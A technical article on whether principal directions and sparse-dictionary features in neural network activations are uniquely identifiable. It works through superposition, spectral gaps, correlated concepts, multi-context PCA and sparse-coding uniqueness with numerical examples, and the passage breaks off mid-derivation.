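# Identifiability of sparse features and principal directions in neural network activations

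## Directions, concepts and what it means to identify one

An *activation* is the vector x of d numbers that a neural network computes at one layer for one input position, such as one word of a text. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who study the internal workings of trained networks, look for directions in this d-dimensional space that stand for concepts, such as a language, a sentiment or a place. They mostly use principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which activations vary most, or a sparse dictionary, which is a larger set of directions, only a few of which are needed to reconstruct any one activation. A direction is *identifiable* when the data and the stated assumptions determine it uniquely, apart from harmless changes such as order, sign or scale. Both methods always return some set of directions, even when another set would fit the data and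 assumptions equally well. A unique set may still not consist of the directions that stand for concepts.

In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) trace the practice to 1991, when Jeffrey Elman applied PCA to the hidden states of a small recurrent network to track how they changed with each word of a sentence. By mid-2024, researchers had applied sparse autoencoders, the usual way to learn a sparse dictionary, to networks with billions of parameters.

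### The linear representation hypothesis

The idea that concepts correspond to directions owes much to word embeddings. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues found that the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" was close to "man" minus "woman", so roughly the same difference separated the male word from the female word in each pair. In the modern version of the idea, networks represent features of the input as directions in activation space. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) credit the spread of this version to *Toy Models of Superposition* by Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022). Lee and colleagues counted two new papers that used the hypothesis's name in 2022 and 447 in 2025.

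A *feature* is a concept variable that researchers suppose to underlie the activations, for instance "this text is in French". It has a value zⱼ on each input and a direction aⱼ of its own. With m features, the hypothesis as Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, state it is that

x ≈ z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ = Az,

where the matrix A has the feature directions as its columns.

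The strong form of the hypothesis covers every feature a network uses, and counterexamples exist. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, argue that some features need more than one dimension. For example, language models represent the days of the week on a circle, which requires a plane. The weak form covers only some features, so no single counterexample can refute it, and Lee and colleagues doubt that it should be called a hypothesis. Each concept therefore needs its own evidence, and the result can depend on how the concept is worded. In a network trained on records of the board game Othello, linear classifiers trained to detect "black" and "white" pieces reached 62 to 75 per cent accuracy, while those trained to detect "mine" and "yours" reached 99 per cent.

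*Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) points out that a flat boundary can separate activations with a concept from those without it even if the concept has no consistent direction, so a successful classifier does not establish that the formula holds. Even when a feature has a direction, the vector used to read the feature may differ from the vector the feature adds. Suppose two features have unit directions 60 degrees apart. A linear readout that responds to the first and ignores the second must be perpendicular to the second, which puts it at least 30 degrees away from the first feature's direction. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, object that analysts routinely treat the reading vector and the added vector as the same kind of object because a computer stores both as d numbers. In the formula above, the feature's direction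 is aⱼ, the vector it adds.

### Superposition

A d-dimensional space has at most d mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model plausibly needs far more concepts than that. In *superposition*, a model represents more features than the space has dimensions by using overlapping directions. This works when features are sparse, meaning that each is zero on most inputs.

Shi and colleagues analyse the smallest case, two features in one dimension. Each feature is independently 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and the activation is their difference, x = z₁ − z₂. A decoder that treats a positive x as the first feature and a negative x as the second errs only when both are active, which happens with probability p². It recovers a share 1 − p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance, or about 95 per cent at p = 0.05. No linear decoder recovers more than half, however rare the features are.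 PCA finds a unique principal direction because the space has only one dimension, but that direction represents two concepts, one at each end.

Elhage and colleagues obtained such arrangements by training very small networks, and wrote at the time that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Superposition in large networks remains an assumption behind the use of sparse dictionaries.

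### The two methods in formulas

PCA starts from the mean activation μ and the covariance matrix

Σ = E[(x − μ)(x − μ)ᵀ],

where E is the average over the data. The *principal directions* are its eigenvectors, the unit vectors vᵢ that satisfy

Σvᵢ = λᵢvᵢ, with λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … ≥ 0.

The eigenvalue λᵢ is the variance of the activations along vᵢ. The first principal direction has the greatest variance, and each later one has the greatest variance among directions perpendicular to all the earlier ones. Reconstructing the centred activations from the first r principal directions gives the smallest mean squared error possible with r directions. There are at most d principal directions, all perpendicular to one another, so PCA cannot return one direction per feature when there are more features than dimensions or when the feature directions are not perpendicular.

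Ranking directions by variance also depends on how length is measured. Stretching a single coordinate of the activation space generally turns the principal directions. Yao and colleagues show that this matters in attention, the part of a transformer that compares vectors called queries with vectors called keys. In ordinary dot-product attention, one can apply any invertible linear map to the keys and a compensating map to the queries without changing the function the network computes. But the principal directions of the keys change, so they are a property of the particular weights rather than of the function. These maps do not change the residual stream, the running vector to which each layer of a transformer adds its output, so they do not cause this problem there.

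A sparse autoencoder is a small network that one trains on a large collection of activations from the network under study. It has an encoder, a sparsifier S and a dictionary D:

u = W(x − b) + e (encoder)
c = S(u) (sparse code)
x̂ = Dc + b (reconstruction)

Here W is the encoder matrix, and b and e are learned offsets. The code c has n entries, usually many more than d, and most of them are zero; the non-zero ones form its *support*. A *latent* is one learned unit, consisting of a column of D (its dictionary direction) and its coefficient in c on each input. Many papers also call latents "features", which confuses what a method has learned with the concept variable it should match. Training minimises the squared error ‖x − x̂‖², and the common variants differ in how they keep the code sparse.

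- ReLU with an L1 penalty sets negative entries of u to zero and adds λ(|c₁| + … + |cₙ|) to the loss, usually with dictionary directions held at unit length so that the penalty cannot be dodged by rescaling. The weight λ controls sparsity only indirectly, and the penalty also shrinks the coefficients that survive.
- TopK keeps the k largest entries of u and sets the rest to zero. The analyst chooses the sparsity level k in advance, and the loss needs no sparsity penalty.
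- JumpReLU passes an entry uᵢ unchanged if it exceeds a learned threshold θᵢ and otherwise sets it to zero. The loss charges for the number of non-zero entries. Because that number changes in jumps, training relies on an approximate gradient near the thresholds.

In all three variants, the encoder computes the code in a single pass. Classical sparse coding instead solves a separate optimisation problem for every activation, so a result about one procedure may not hold for the other.

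### What reconstruction leaves open

Suppose that the linear formula holds exactly. For any invertible m × m matrix R,

x = Az = (AR)(R⁻¹z).

The columns of AR are mixtures of the original directions, and the entries of R⁻¹z are mixtures of the original feature values, but their product gives exactly the same activations. A perfect reconstruction is therefore no evidence for A over AR, and choosing the directions requires a criterion beyond reconstruction.

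PCA makes the choice by requiring perpendicular directions, ordered by variance. If the two features 60 degrees apart are independent and each has variance 1, the covariance matrix has eigenvalues 1.5 and 0.5. Its first eigenvector lies exactly halfway between the two feature directions, and its second is perpendicular to the first. Everyone who runs PCA on enough of this data gets the same two directions, neither of which is a feature direction.

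Sparse dictionary methods prefer directions that give sparse codes. Suppose two feature directions are mixed by a 45-degree rotation. An input with only the first feature active has the code (1, 0) in the original directions and about (0.71, −0.71) in the rotated ones, so the rotation adds a second non-zero entry and raises the L1 penalty from 1 to 1.41. If both features are active at strength 1, the rotation instead turns (1, 1) into (1.41, 0), which removes a non-zero entry and lowers the penalty from 2 to 1.41. Which directions give the sparser codes across a dataset therefore depends on how often the features occur together.

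Yao and colleagues describe how, in general, penalizing each coefficient separately restricts R to signed permutations, which only reorder coefficients and flip their signs. A ReLU also fixes the signs, because it forbids negative coefficients. This result concerns only the symmetry of the penalty, so a quite different dictionary might still reach the same total loss. Ruling that out requires conditions on which combinations of features occur in the data.

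Superposition adds a second gap, because when there are more features than dimensions, even knowing A is not enough to determine z from the activation. Shi and colleagues give the example of three features in a plane, with directions 120 degrees apart. When all three are equally active, their contributions cancel to zero, and no decoder can distinguish this input from one with no active features. Features must be sparse enough to rule out such cases before anyone can recover their values, let alone learn their directions.

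### Grades of identifiability

How well a method identifies its directions depends on how much freedom its assumptions leave in R. In the best case, R can only reorder, flip and rescale the directions, so each concept keeps its own line. Shi and colleagues use "identification" only for this case. They distinguish it from the weaker finding that some decoder can read a feature's value, which can hold even when the feature's direction has not been identified.

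Often R can still rotate several directions within the space they span. In PCA, this happens when two perpendicular features have equal variance. The variance is then the same in every direction within their plane, so any two perpendicular vectors in the plane are valid eigenvectors. The data determine the plane but not the feature directions within it, which is called *subspace-level recovery*. For PCA, a spectral gap, meaning a distance between the eigenvalues, removes this remaining freedom. If R can be any invertible matrix, the data determine only the span of all the directions. With more features than dimensions, that span is usually the whole activation space, and the concept directions are not identified at all.

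How closely two representations agree depends on which transformations are allowed when matching them. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, compared the representations of networks with the same design and data but separate training runs. For two copies of the language model Pythia-160M, the average mismatch was 0.219 of the width of the space when they allowed only a reordering of coordinates. It fell to 0.150 with the best rotation and rescaling, and to 0.131 with the best linear map. For a pair of masked autoencoders, networks that learn to fill in missing parts of their input, the figures were 0.197, 0.109 and 0.036. The autoencoders therefore agree closely if any linear map is allowed, but rather poorly if individual coordinates are meant to be meaningful. These comparisons are between whole networks, but the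 same choice arises when comparing dictionaries learned from one network.

### The same answer and the right answer

Nelson and colleagues also distinguish two properties that are often both called "identifiable". *Statistical identifiability* means that every best solution of the training problem gives the same representation, up to the permitted changes. *Structural identifiability* means that every best solution matches the true variables behind the data, up to the same changes. The structural property implies the statistical one, since two solutions that both match the truth must match each other. The converse is false. In the 60-degree example, PCA gives the same answer every time, but that answer is wrong if the aim is to find the two features.

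Identifiability concerns the limits that remain even with infinitely many observations, rather than the errors of a finite sample. *A general theory of identification (2020)* credits the term "identification" to the economist Tjalling Koopmans, who drew this distinction in 1949. In practice, training an autoencoder seldom reaches the best possible solution. Two runs from different random seeds may therefore disagree because the objective has several equally good solutions, because there were too few data, or because the optimiser stopped in different places. The disagreement alone does not show which of these is the cause. Agreement between runs, called *run-to-run stability*, is necessary for identifiability in practice but cannot prove that the directions are correct.

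Features found in a trained network cannot be checked directly for correctness, because there is no list of the network's true features to compare them with. Indirect scores are a weak substitute. Shi and colleagues cite a 2026 result in which sparse autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. Also, some concepts, such as the days of the week, do not correspond to a single direction.

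Whether a direction is identifiable matters to anyone who uses it. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models (2026)* states that activation steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations, relies on the assumption that concepts are linear directions. When researchers at Anthropic strengthened one latent in Claude 3 Sonnet, its text shifted towards the topic of the Golden Gate Bridge. Anyone who names a latent after a concept, steers with it, or monitors it for signs of deception assumes that its direction is not an accident of training. Yao and colleagues consider the reply that a trained network's geometry is a fact about that network, whatever another training run would have produced. They accept this, and ask for evidence across seeds only when someone claims more than that. The reply is a good defence of a steering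 vector that demonstrably works in the network at hand, but a weaker defence of a dictionary. Two autoencoders trained on the same frozen network describe the same object, so if they divide it into different concepts, the network's uniqueness cannot explain the difference.

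## Theory of principal directions: spectral gaps and correlated concepts

The principal directions are unique only when the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix differ. Even then, they generally match the feature directions only if the features are perpendicular and uncorrelated. Correlation between two concepts can make the leading direction easier to reproduce while turning it away from both concepts' directions.

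### Equal eigenvalues

Take two principal directions v₁ and v₂ with eigenvalues λ₁ and λ₂. In the plane they span, the variance of the activations along the direction at an angle φ from v₁ is

λ₁cos²φ + λ₂sin²φ.

If λ₁ is larger than λ₂, the variance is greatest at φ = 0, so v₁ is unique apart from its sign. If the two eigenvalues are equal, the variance does not depend on φ, so any direction in the plane could serve as v₁. PCA software still returns two vectors, but which two depends on the sample or on rounding errors. The plane remains unique as long as no other eigenvalue equals these two.

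In a finite sample, the eigenvalues are almost never exactly equal, because sampling error separates them. Szwagier and Pennec (2023), in *The curse of isotropy*, argue that most users therefore overlook the problem. They propose comparing a Gaussian model with separate eigenvalues to a simpler one with equal eigenvalues, and keeping the simpler model unless the data justify the extra parameters. With 1,000 samples, they would treat two eigenvalues as equal if the smaller is less than 21 per cent below the larger.

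The Bayesian information criterion, a standard way to balance fit against simplicity, gives the same figure. Separate eigenvalues require two extra parameters, one eigenvalue and one angle of rotation. With 1000 samples, the penalty for these is 2 ln 1000, or about 13.8. Eigenvalues of 1 and 0.79 improve the fit by about 13.9 on the same scale, just enough to exceed the penalty. With a million samples, the threshold falls to about 1 per cent. Researchers can easily collect a million activations, but activations from the same text are not independent, so the effective number of samples is smaller. Where eigenvalues are too close to separate, Szwagier and Pennec recommend reporting the subspace instead of the individual directions.

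### The Davis–Kahan theorem

How far can an estimated principal direction be from the true one? Let Σ be the true covariance matrix and Σ̂ the estimate from a sample. Write ‖Σ̂ − Σ‖ for the spectral norm of the difference, which is the largest error in the variance along any unit direction. In 1970 Chandler Davis and William Kahan bounded the angle in terms of this error and a gap between eigenvalues. Their original gap involves eigenvalues of both matrices. Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014), in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*, gave a version that needs a gap only in the true covariance matrix. For a single principal direction it is

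sin Θ ≤ 2‖Σ̂ − Σ‖ / gap,

where Θ is the angle between the true and the estimated direction, and the gap is the distance from the direction's eigenvalue to the nearest other eigenvalue.

Suppose the estimation error is 0.05. With a gap of 0.1, the bound is 2 × 0.05 / 0.1 = 1, which is no restriction because a sine never exceeds 1. With a gap of 0.8, the bound is 0.125, so the estimated direction lies within about 7 degrees of the true one. Collecting more data shrinks the error, typically in proportion to 1/√n for n independent samples, but leaves the gap unchanged. A smaller gap therefore requires more data to reach the same accuracy, and if the gap is zero, no amount of data can identify the direction.

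Davis and Kahan stated their theorem for subspaces. *Spectral clustering and the high-dimensional stochastic blockmodel* (2010) explains that this avoids the difficulty with repeated eigenvalues. A list of principal angles between two subspaces replaces the angle between two lines, and researchers also use these angles to compare learned representations. *G-HIVE* (2025), a paper on regression with hidden variables, gives the general form of the variant by Yu and colleagues. This form covers any block of consecutive eigenvalues with a gap above and below it. Eigenvalues inside the block can be arbitrarily close or equal, but the estimated eigenvectors match the true ones only after an unknown rotation or reflection within the block.

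For example, let the eigenvalues be 1.00, 0.95 and 0.15, again with an estimation error of 0.05. The gap between the two largest is 0.05, so the bound for the first direction is 2, which is useless. *Robust and Differentially Private Principal Component Analysis* (Kim and Jung, 2025) uses a version of the theorem in which the same formula bounds the largest principal angle between the true and estimated leading subspaces. The plane of the first two directions is separated from the third by 0.8, so the sample determines this plane to within about 7 degrees. The theorem gives no guarantee for the individual directions inside the plane, so this is a simple case of subspace-level recovery.

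### Why eigenvalues are stable and eigenvectors are not

Eigenvalues need no gap. Shoff (2026), in *The spectral neuron*, cites the classical result that

|λₖ(Σ̂) − λₖ(Σ)| ≤ ‖Σ̂ − Σ‖ for every k.

The reason is easiest to see for the largest eigenvalue, which is the maximum variance along any unit direction. If the variance along every direction changes by at most 0.05, so does the maximum. The eigenvector is the direction that attains this maximum, and it can change a lot when several directions have nearly the same variance.

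If two variables each have variance 1 and no covariance, a small change can determine the leading principal direction. Adding 0.001 to the variance of the first variable makes the leading direction the first axis. Adding a covariance of 0.001 instead puts it at 45 degrees to both axes. Both changes are the same size, and both give a largest eigenvalue of 1.001. Two PCA runs can therefore find different components even when the variance explained by each component is nearly the same in both runs.

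The same reasoning applies when Σ̂ comes from a different population, such as another collection of texts, but the difference between the matrices then need not shrink as the samples grow. Riasat (2026), in *When Marginals Match but Structure Fails*, adds a covariance ε between two Gaussian variables with variances 3 and 1, which leaves each variable's own distribution unchanged. By Riasat's exact formula, the leading direction turns by 13 degrees at ε = 0.5 and by 34 degrees at ε = 2.5.

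Riasat measures the difference between the matrices by the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, which gives a weaker bound than the spectral norm. At ε = 0.5, the Frobenius bound allows a rotation of up to 45 degrees and the spectral bound up to 30, but the true rotation is 13 degrees. The direction can therefore be stable even when the Davis–Kahan bound is too large to guarantee it.

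### Too few samples in a large space

A clear gap in the true covariance may still be useless if the activations have thousands of dimensions and the sample is small. Statisticians study this with the *spiked covariance model*. The activations have noise of variance σ² in every direction, plus a signal of variance ℓσ² along one direction v. The true gap is ℓσ², so v is identifiable in the limit of infinite data. But when the number of dimensions d and the number of samples n are both large, the leading sample direction is informative only if

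ℓ > √(d/n).

This is the BBP threshold, after the mathematicians Jinho Baik, Gérard Ben Arous and Sandrine Péché. Below it, the leading sample direction becomes perpendicular to v as d and n grow in proportion, so it carries no information about v. Above it, the angle Θ between the two approaches a definite value given by

cos²Θ = (1 − d/(nℓ²)) / (1 + d/(nℓ)).

For activations with 4,096 dimensions and a signal as strong as the noise (ℓ = 1), the threshold with 200 samples is about 4.5, so PCA cannot find the signal. With 10,000 samples the threshold falls to 0.64, but the estimated direction is still about 50 degrees off. A million samples reduce the error to about 5 degrees.

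Xu (2026), in *Spectral Edge Dynamics*, states the threshold in an equivalent form for a network's parameter updates during training. Even with about 10⁸ dimensions and only about 10 samples, Xu finds every observed component at least nine times above the threshold, because the noise is so weak. Xu expects the threshold to matter with around a thousand dimensions, many more samples, or stronger noise. Activations typically have a thousand dimensions or more, so whether the threshold matters for them depends on how strong a concept is relative to the other variation in the activations.

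Sampling noise also produces gaps that do not exist in the population. If the true variance is 1 in all 4,096 directions, every true eigenvalue equals 1, but the eigenvalues from 10,000 samples range from about 2.7 down to 0.13. A plot of explained variance falls steadily even though no direction has more variance than any other. The Davis–Kahan bound uses the true gap, so putting one of these sample gaps into the formula gives false confidence.

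A few very large activations can further increase the estimation error. To reduce this error, Kim and Jung take differences between pairs of data points and limit the length of each difference before computing the covariance. This preserves the principal directions and their order for elliptical distributions, a family that includes the Gaussian and many heavy-tailed distributions. However, activations built from sparse features are not elliptical in general.

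Suppose one feature has strength 10 on 1 per cent of inputs and another, perpendicular to it, has strength 1 on half of them. Their variances are about 0.99 and 0.25, so ordinary PCA ranks the rare feature first. If the differences between pairs of activations are all scaled to the same length, the common feature comes first, because far more pairs of inputs differ in it. Making PCA robust to outliers can therefore discard the rare, strong features that researchers are looking for.

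### Two correlated concepts

So far the problem has been to recover the true principal directions. Suppose now that the covariance matrix is known exactly. Let two concepts have perpendicular unit directions a₁ and a₂, variances s₁ and s₂ with s₁ at least as large as s₂, and a covariance c. Along the direction at an angle θ from a₁ towards a₂, the variance is

s₁cos²θ + s₂sin²θ + 2c sin θ cos θ
= (s₁ + s₂)/2 + ((s₁ − s₂)/2) cos 2θ + c sin 2θ.

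Setting the derivative to zero gives the angle of the leading principal direction:

tan 2θ = 2c / (s₁ − s₂).

The two eigenvalues differ by √((s₁ − s₂)² + 4c²), and this gap determines whether the direction is unique. The angle depends on the covariance c relative to the difference between the variances, s₁ − s₂. A weak correlation therefore turns the direction a long way when two concepts have similar variances.

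| Variances s₁, s₂ | Covariance c | Correlation | Angle from the first concept | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0° | 0.10 |
| 1.0, 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.11 | 32° | 0.22 |
| 1.0, 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.22 | 7° | 0.82 |
| 1.0, 1.0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 45° | 0.02 |

With variances of 1.0 and 0.9, a correlation of only 0.11 moves the leading direction 32 degrees away from the first concept. It also more than doubles the gap, from 0.10 to 0.22. With an estimation error of 0.01, Davis–Kahan guarantees that PCA finds this direction to within about 5 degrees. PCA will therefore find similar directions in different samples, all of them far from the first concept. With variances of 1.0 and 0.2, the leading direction is only 7 degrees from the first concept, even though the correlation is twice as strong.

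The rotated direction is approximately 0.85a₁ + 0.53a₂. An analyst who treats it as the first concept will read 0.53 on an input that contains only the second concept, at strength 1. The second principal direction must be perpendicular to the first, so it is also off by 32 degrees. The plane spanned by the two concepts is unaffected, so an analyst can still report that plane correctly.

A better algorithm for analysing the covariance matrix cannot solve this problem, because different pairs of concepts can produce the same matrix. Two concepts with variances of 1.0 and 0.9 and a covariance of 0.1 give the same matrix as two uncorrelated concepts with variances of about 1.06 and 0.84 whose directions are rotated by 32 degrees. The two cases can differ in which activations occur, for example in how often only one concept is active, but the covariance matrix does not contain this information.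 Independent component analysis and sparse dictionaries use such information.

In activations, the covariance comes from co-occurrence. If two features are either 0 or 1, their covariance is the probability that both are active minus the product of their separate probabilities. Suppose "this text is in French" and "this text mentions France" are each active on 10 per cent of inputs, and both are active on 5 per cent. Their variances are 0.09 and their covariance is 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04. Because the variances are equal, the leading direction is halfway between the two concepts, and the other principal direction represents their difference. Changing the mix of texts changes these probabilities, which can rotate the principal directions even though the network and its feature directions stay the same.

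Not subtracting the mean has a similar effect, even when the features are independent. Suppose one feature is active on 50 per cent of inputs and a perpendicular one on 40 per cent, independently and at strength 1. After centring, their covariance is zero and PCA finds both directions exactly. Without centring, the averages of the squares are 0.5 and 0.4, and the average of the product is 0.2. By the same formula, the leading direction is 38 degrees from the first feature.

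### Features that are not perpendicular

Correlation is not the only obstacle. For uncorrelated features with variances s₁ to sₘ, multiplying the covariance matrix by the first feature direction gives

Σa₁ = s₁a₁ + s₂(a₂·a₁)a₂ + … + sₘ(aₘ·a₁)aₘ.

a₁ is a principal direction only if the result is a multiple of a₁. If the feature directions are linearly independent (none is a linear combination of the others), this happens only when a₁ is perpendicular to every other feature with non-zero variance.

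A large difference in variance reduces the error, but mostly for the stronger feature. If two uncorrelated features are 60 degrees apart with variances of 1.0 and 0.2, the leading principal direction is about 5 degrees from the stronger one. The second principal direction must be perpendicular to the first, so it is 35 degrees from the weaker feature. Later principal directions therefore call for more caution than the first, even if all the eigenvalues are well separated.

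Superposition leaves PCA with fewer directions than features, and it can also remove the gaps between eigenvalues. In the earlier example from Shi and colleagues, three features lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart. If they are uncorrelated and each has variance 1, their covariance matrix is 1.5 times the identity matrix. The variance is then the same along every line in the plane, so PCA cannot single out a direction, even though the data contain three distinct feature directions. If the variance of one feature is raised to 1.5, the leading principal direction matches that feature exactly, but the second is perpendicular to it and lies 30 degrees from the lines of the other two features.

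### Comparing several contexts

One covariance matrix leaves open which of many sets of directions produced it. Several can settle the matter if the concepts vary by different amounts in different groups of inputs. Such groups, called contexts, might be texts of different genres. The statistician Bernhard Flury studied principal directions common to several groups in the 1980s, but required them to be perpendicular. Wang, Bhate and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-context principal component analysis*, drop that requirement. Their model of the covariance matrix in context i is

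Σᵢ = ABᵢAᵀ.

The columns of A are unit directions that all contexts share. The diagonal matrix Bᵢ holds the variance of each feature in context i. Finding one A that fits every context is called joint diagonalisation.

Take two uncorrelated features that are 60 degrees apart. In context 1 both have variance 1, and in context 2 the second feature has only variance 0.25. Then

Σ₁ − Σ₂ = 0.75a₂a₂ᵀ
4Σ₂ − Σ₁ = 3a₁a₁ᵀ.

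Each right-hand side contains a single feature, so it determines that feature's direction exactly. PCA on context 1 alone would return the direction halfway between the two features and the direction perpendicular to that, neither of which is a feature direction.

In practice the multiples to subtract are unknown, but with two contexts the matrix Σ₁Σ₂⁻¹ gives them, provided Σ₂ is invertible. Its eigenvectors are the feature directions, and its eigenvalues are the ratios of each feature's variance in context 1 to its variance in context 2. Here the ratios are 1 and 4. If they were equal, the eigenvalue would repeat and the directions would be ambiguous, as with repeated eigenvalues in ordinary PCA.

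The general condition concerns each feature's variance profile, the list of its variances across the contexts. Wang and colleagues prove that the directions are unique, apart from order and sign, if they are linearly independent and no two profiles are proportional. The proof treats the stack of covariance matrices as a three-index array and applies Kruskal's theorem, which gives conditions under which such an array breaks down into simple parts in only one way.

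If two profiles are proportional, the directions are not unique. In the simplest case they are equal, and

a₁a₁ᵀ + a₂a₂ᵀ = ½(a₁ + a₂)(a₁ + a₂)ᵀ + ½(a₁ − a₂)(a₁ − a₂)ᵀ.

The sum and the difference of the two features then fit every context as well as the features themselves. Adding contexts in which both variances double or both halve does not help. Separating French text from mentions of France requires contexts in which the two variances change by different factors.

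For perpendicular directions the condition is weaker, since the variance profiles need only differ. PCA on a single covariance matrix fails when two eigenvalues coincide, which requires only one equation to hold, while joint diagonalisation of k contexts fails only if two features have equal variances in every context, which requires k equations to hold. Wang and colleagues argue that joint diagonalisation should therefore usually be further from an ambiguous case and less sensitive to sampling error. Their guarantee for finite samples is narrower than the uniqueness result because it assumes that the directions are close to perpendicular and that the variance profiles overlap little.

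One test of multi-context PCA used artificial data with 60 random directions in 100 dimensions, 50 contexts and 1,000 samples per context. Each direction was present in about a fifth of the contexts. Multi-context PCA was one of three accurate methods among the 13 compared, and the other two took 30 and 300 times as long. A second test used handwritten digits laid over photographs of clouds and grass. One context had only backgrounds, another had backgrounds with the digits 0 and 2, and a third had backgrounds with 1 and 2. No two digits had proportional profiles, and multi-context PCA recovered an image of each digit along with the contexts in which it appeared. Ordinary PCA did not produce interpretable images.

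Wang and colleagues also applied the method to the language model BERT. They took its activations for the word "human" in books from Project Gutenberg and grouped them by 20-year period and by whether the book was science or fiction. Of ten directions, two appeared in both science and fiction. One ran from humans as natural objects, mentioned alongside geography and geology, to humans as holders of rights and social relations. The work that scored highest on it was an 1859 article by Thomas Henry Huxley on Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. PCA on science, on fiction, or on both together did not reproduce either direction, which shows that the methods differ. It is less clear whether the new directions are the model's own, because Wang and colleagues labeled them by reading the sentences at each end and had no known answer to check the labels against.

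The central assumption is that Bᵢ is diagonal, meaning that features are uncorrelated within every context. Differences in variance between contexts do not remove a correlation that persists in all of them. Suppose two perpendicular concepts have a correlation of 0.5 in each of two contexts. Both have variance 1 in the first context, and their variances are 1 and 0.25 in the second. PCA on the average of the two covariance matrices is 32 degrees off for both concepts. Joint diagonalisation returns a unique answer with smaller errors, but it is still 10 degrees off for one concept and 20 degrees off for the other.

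With only two contexts, the fit cannot reveal this mistake, because any two invertible covariance matrices have an exact joint diagonalisation. With three or more, the model has fewer free parameters than the covariance matrices have entries, so a poor fit can be evidence against it. Wang and colleagues choose the number of directions partly by whether repeated runs agree, which checks stability but does not test the assumption that features are uncorrelated.

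Their uniqueness results also cover at most as many directions as the activations have dimensions. They note that the approach could in principle extend to more directions than dimensions, but they do not develop that case, which superposition requires.

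## Theory of sparse dictionaries: when the directions are unique

Independent component analysis and sparse dictionary learning both use information that a covariance matrix lacks, such as how often a feature fires alone. Under suitable assumptions, this information determines the direction of every feature, even if the directions are not perpendicular or outnumber the dimensions. Both methods are less reliable when features often co-occur.

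### Independent components

Take the linear formula x = Az with as many features as dimensions, and scale each feature to variance 1. If the features are uncorrelated, the covariance matrix is AAᵀ. For any rotation Q,

(AQ)(AQ)ᵀ = AQQᵀAᵀ = AAᵀ,

so the rotated directions AQ fit the covariance matrix as well as the true ones. PCA removes this freedom by insisting on perpendicular directions. Comon (1994), in *Independent Component Analysis, a new concept?*, removed it with a stronger statistical requirement. Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for directions whose coefficients are as independent as possible, so that the value of one carries no information about the others. Zero correlation is only the part of independence that shows up in a covariance matrix.

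The first step is usually whitening, a linear map that gives the activations variance 1 in every direction. It makes the feature directions perpendicular, even if they started 60 degrees apart, and leaves only a rotation to find. One way to find it is to measure the excess kurtosis along each direction. This fourth-order statistic is zero for a Gaussian variable and large for one that is usually near zero and occasionally far from it. For two independent features with excess kurtosis κ₁ and κ₂, the value along the direction at an angle φ from the first is

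κ₁cos⁴φ + κ₂sin⁴φ.

A feature that is 1 on 5 per cent of inputs and 0 otherwise has an excess kurtosis of about 15. With two such features, excess kurtosis is 15 along either feature's direction and 7.5 halfway between them, so the feature directions are where it peaks. If both features are Gaussian, excess kurtosis is zero in every direction. No other statistic can identify the feature directions either, because whitened Gaussian activations have the same distribution after any rotation. If only one feature is Gaussian, excess kurtosis still identifies the other's direction, and the Gaussian feature's direction is the one perpendicular to it.

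The general theorem has the same form: the directions are identifiable, apart from order and scale, if and only if at most one feature is Gaussian. *A New Concept for Separability Problems in Blind Source Separation* traces Comon's proof to the Darmois–Skitovitch theorem, which states that if two mixtures of the same independent variables are independent, every variable that enters both must be Gaussian. If several features are Gaussian, ICA can still separate the others, but it recovers only the subspace that the Gaussian ones span. Identifiability does not require large excess kurtosis. Two features that are each active on 21 per cent of inputs have almost none, so the statistic above cannot separate them even though their directions are identifiable.

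When there are more features than dimensions, even one Gaussian feature can make the directions ambiguous. Suppose three features lie in a plane, where the third is Gaussian and each of the other two is a non-Gaussian signal plus some Gaussian noise. The third direction can then turn slightly without changing the distribution of activations, because the noise in the other two can change to compensate. In *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis*, Wang and Seigal (2024) give a necessary and sufficient condition for the directions to be unique in this overcomplete case. They derive it by studying matrices of the form aaᵀ, which describe the covariance that a single direction contributes.

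Independence is a poor assumption for many concepts. For example, French text mentions France more often than other text does. Sparse dictionary learning instead assumes that only a few features are active on each input.

### Codes for a known dictionary

Suppose first that we know the dictionary D and need to find only the code c in x = Dc. When D has more directions than dimensions, this equation generally has infinitely many solutions. Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad (2009) ask when the sparsest solution is unique, and whether a simple test can confirm that a candidate is the sparsest.

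The *spark* of a dictionary D is the size of its smallest linearly dependent set of directions. If the spark is greater than 2k, no activation has two different codes with at most k non-zero entries each. Suppose two such codes c and c′ give the same activation, so that Dc = Dc′. Then D(c − c′) = 0, and c − c′ has at most 2k non-zero entries. Any set of 2k or fewer directions is linearly independent, so c − c′ must be zero. Conversely, if some set of 2k or fewer directions is linearly dependent, splitting it into two halves gives two different codes for the same activation, each with at most k non-zero entries.

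The directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1)/√2 in the plane have spark 3, because no two are parallel but any three vectors in a plane are linearly dependent. With k = 1, the spark exceeds 2k, so codes are unique. With k = 2, it does not, and the point (1, 1) has two codes, since it is both the sum of the first two directions and √2 times the third. Choosing the sparsest code picks out the second of these, but it does not always give a unique answer. The point (2, 1) is twice the first direction plus the second, and also the first direction plus √2 times the third. Both codes have two non-zero entries, and no code has only one.

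In d dimensions the spark is at most d + 1, so if there are more directions than dimensions, unique codes require k to be at most d/2. Garfinkle and Hillar (2016), in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, note that almost every dictionary reaches this limit. Checking that a given dictionary does so is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient general method is known. Researchers therefore use quantities that are easier to compute, such as the *mutual coherence* μ, the largest absolute cosine between two different directions. Suppose that Dc = 0 for a code with p non-zero entries, the largest of which is cᵢ. Taking the inner product with the ith direction gives

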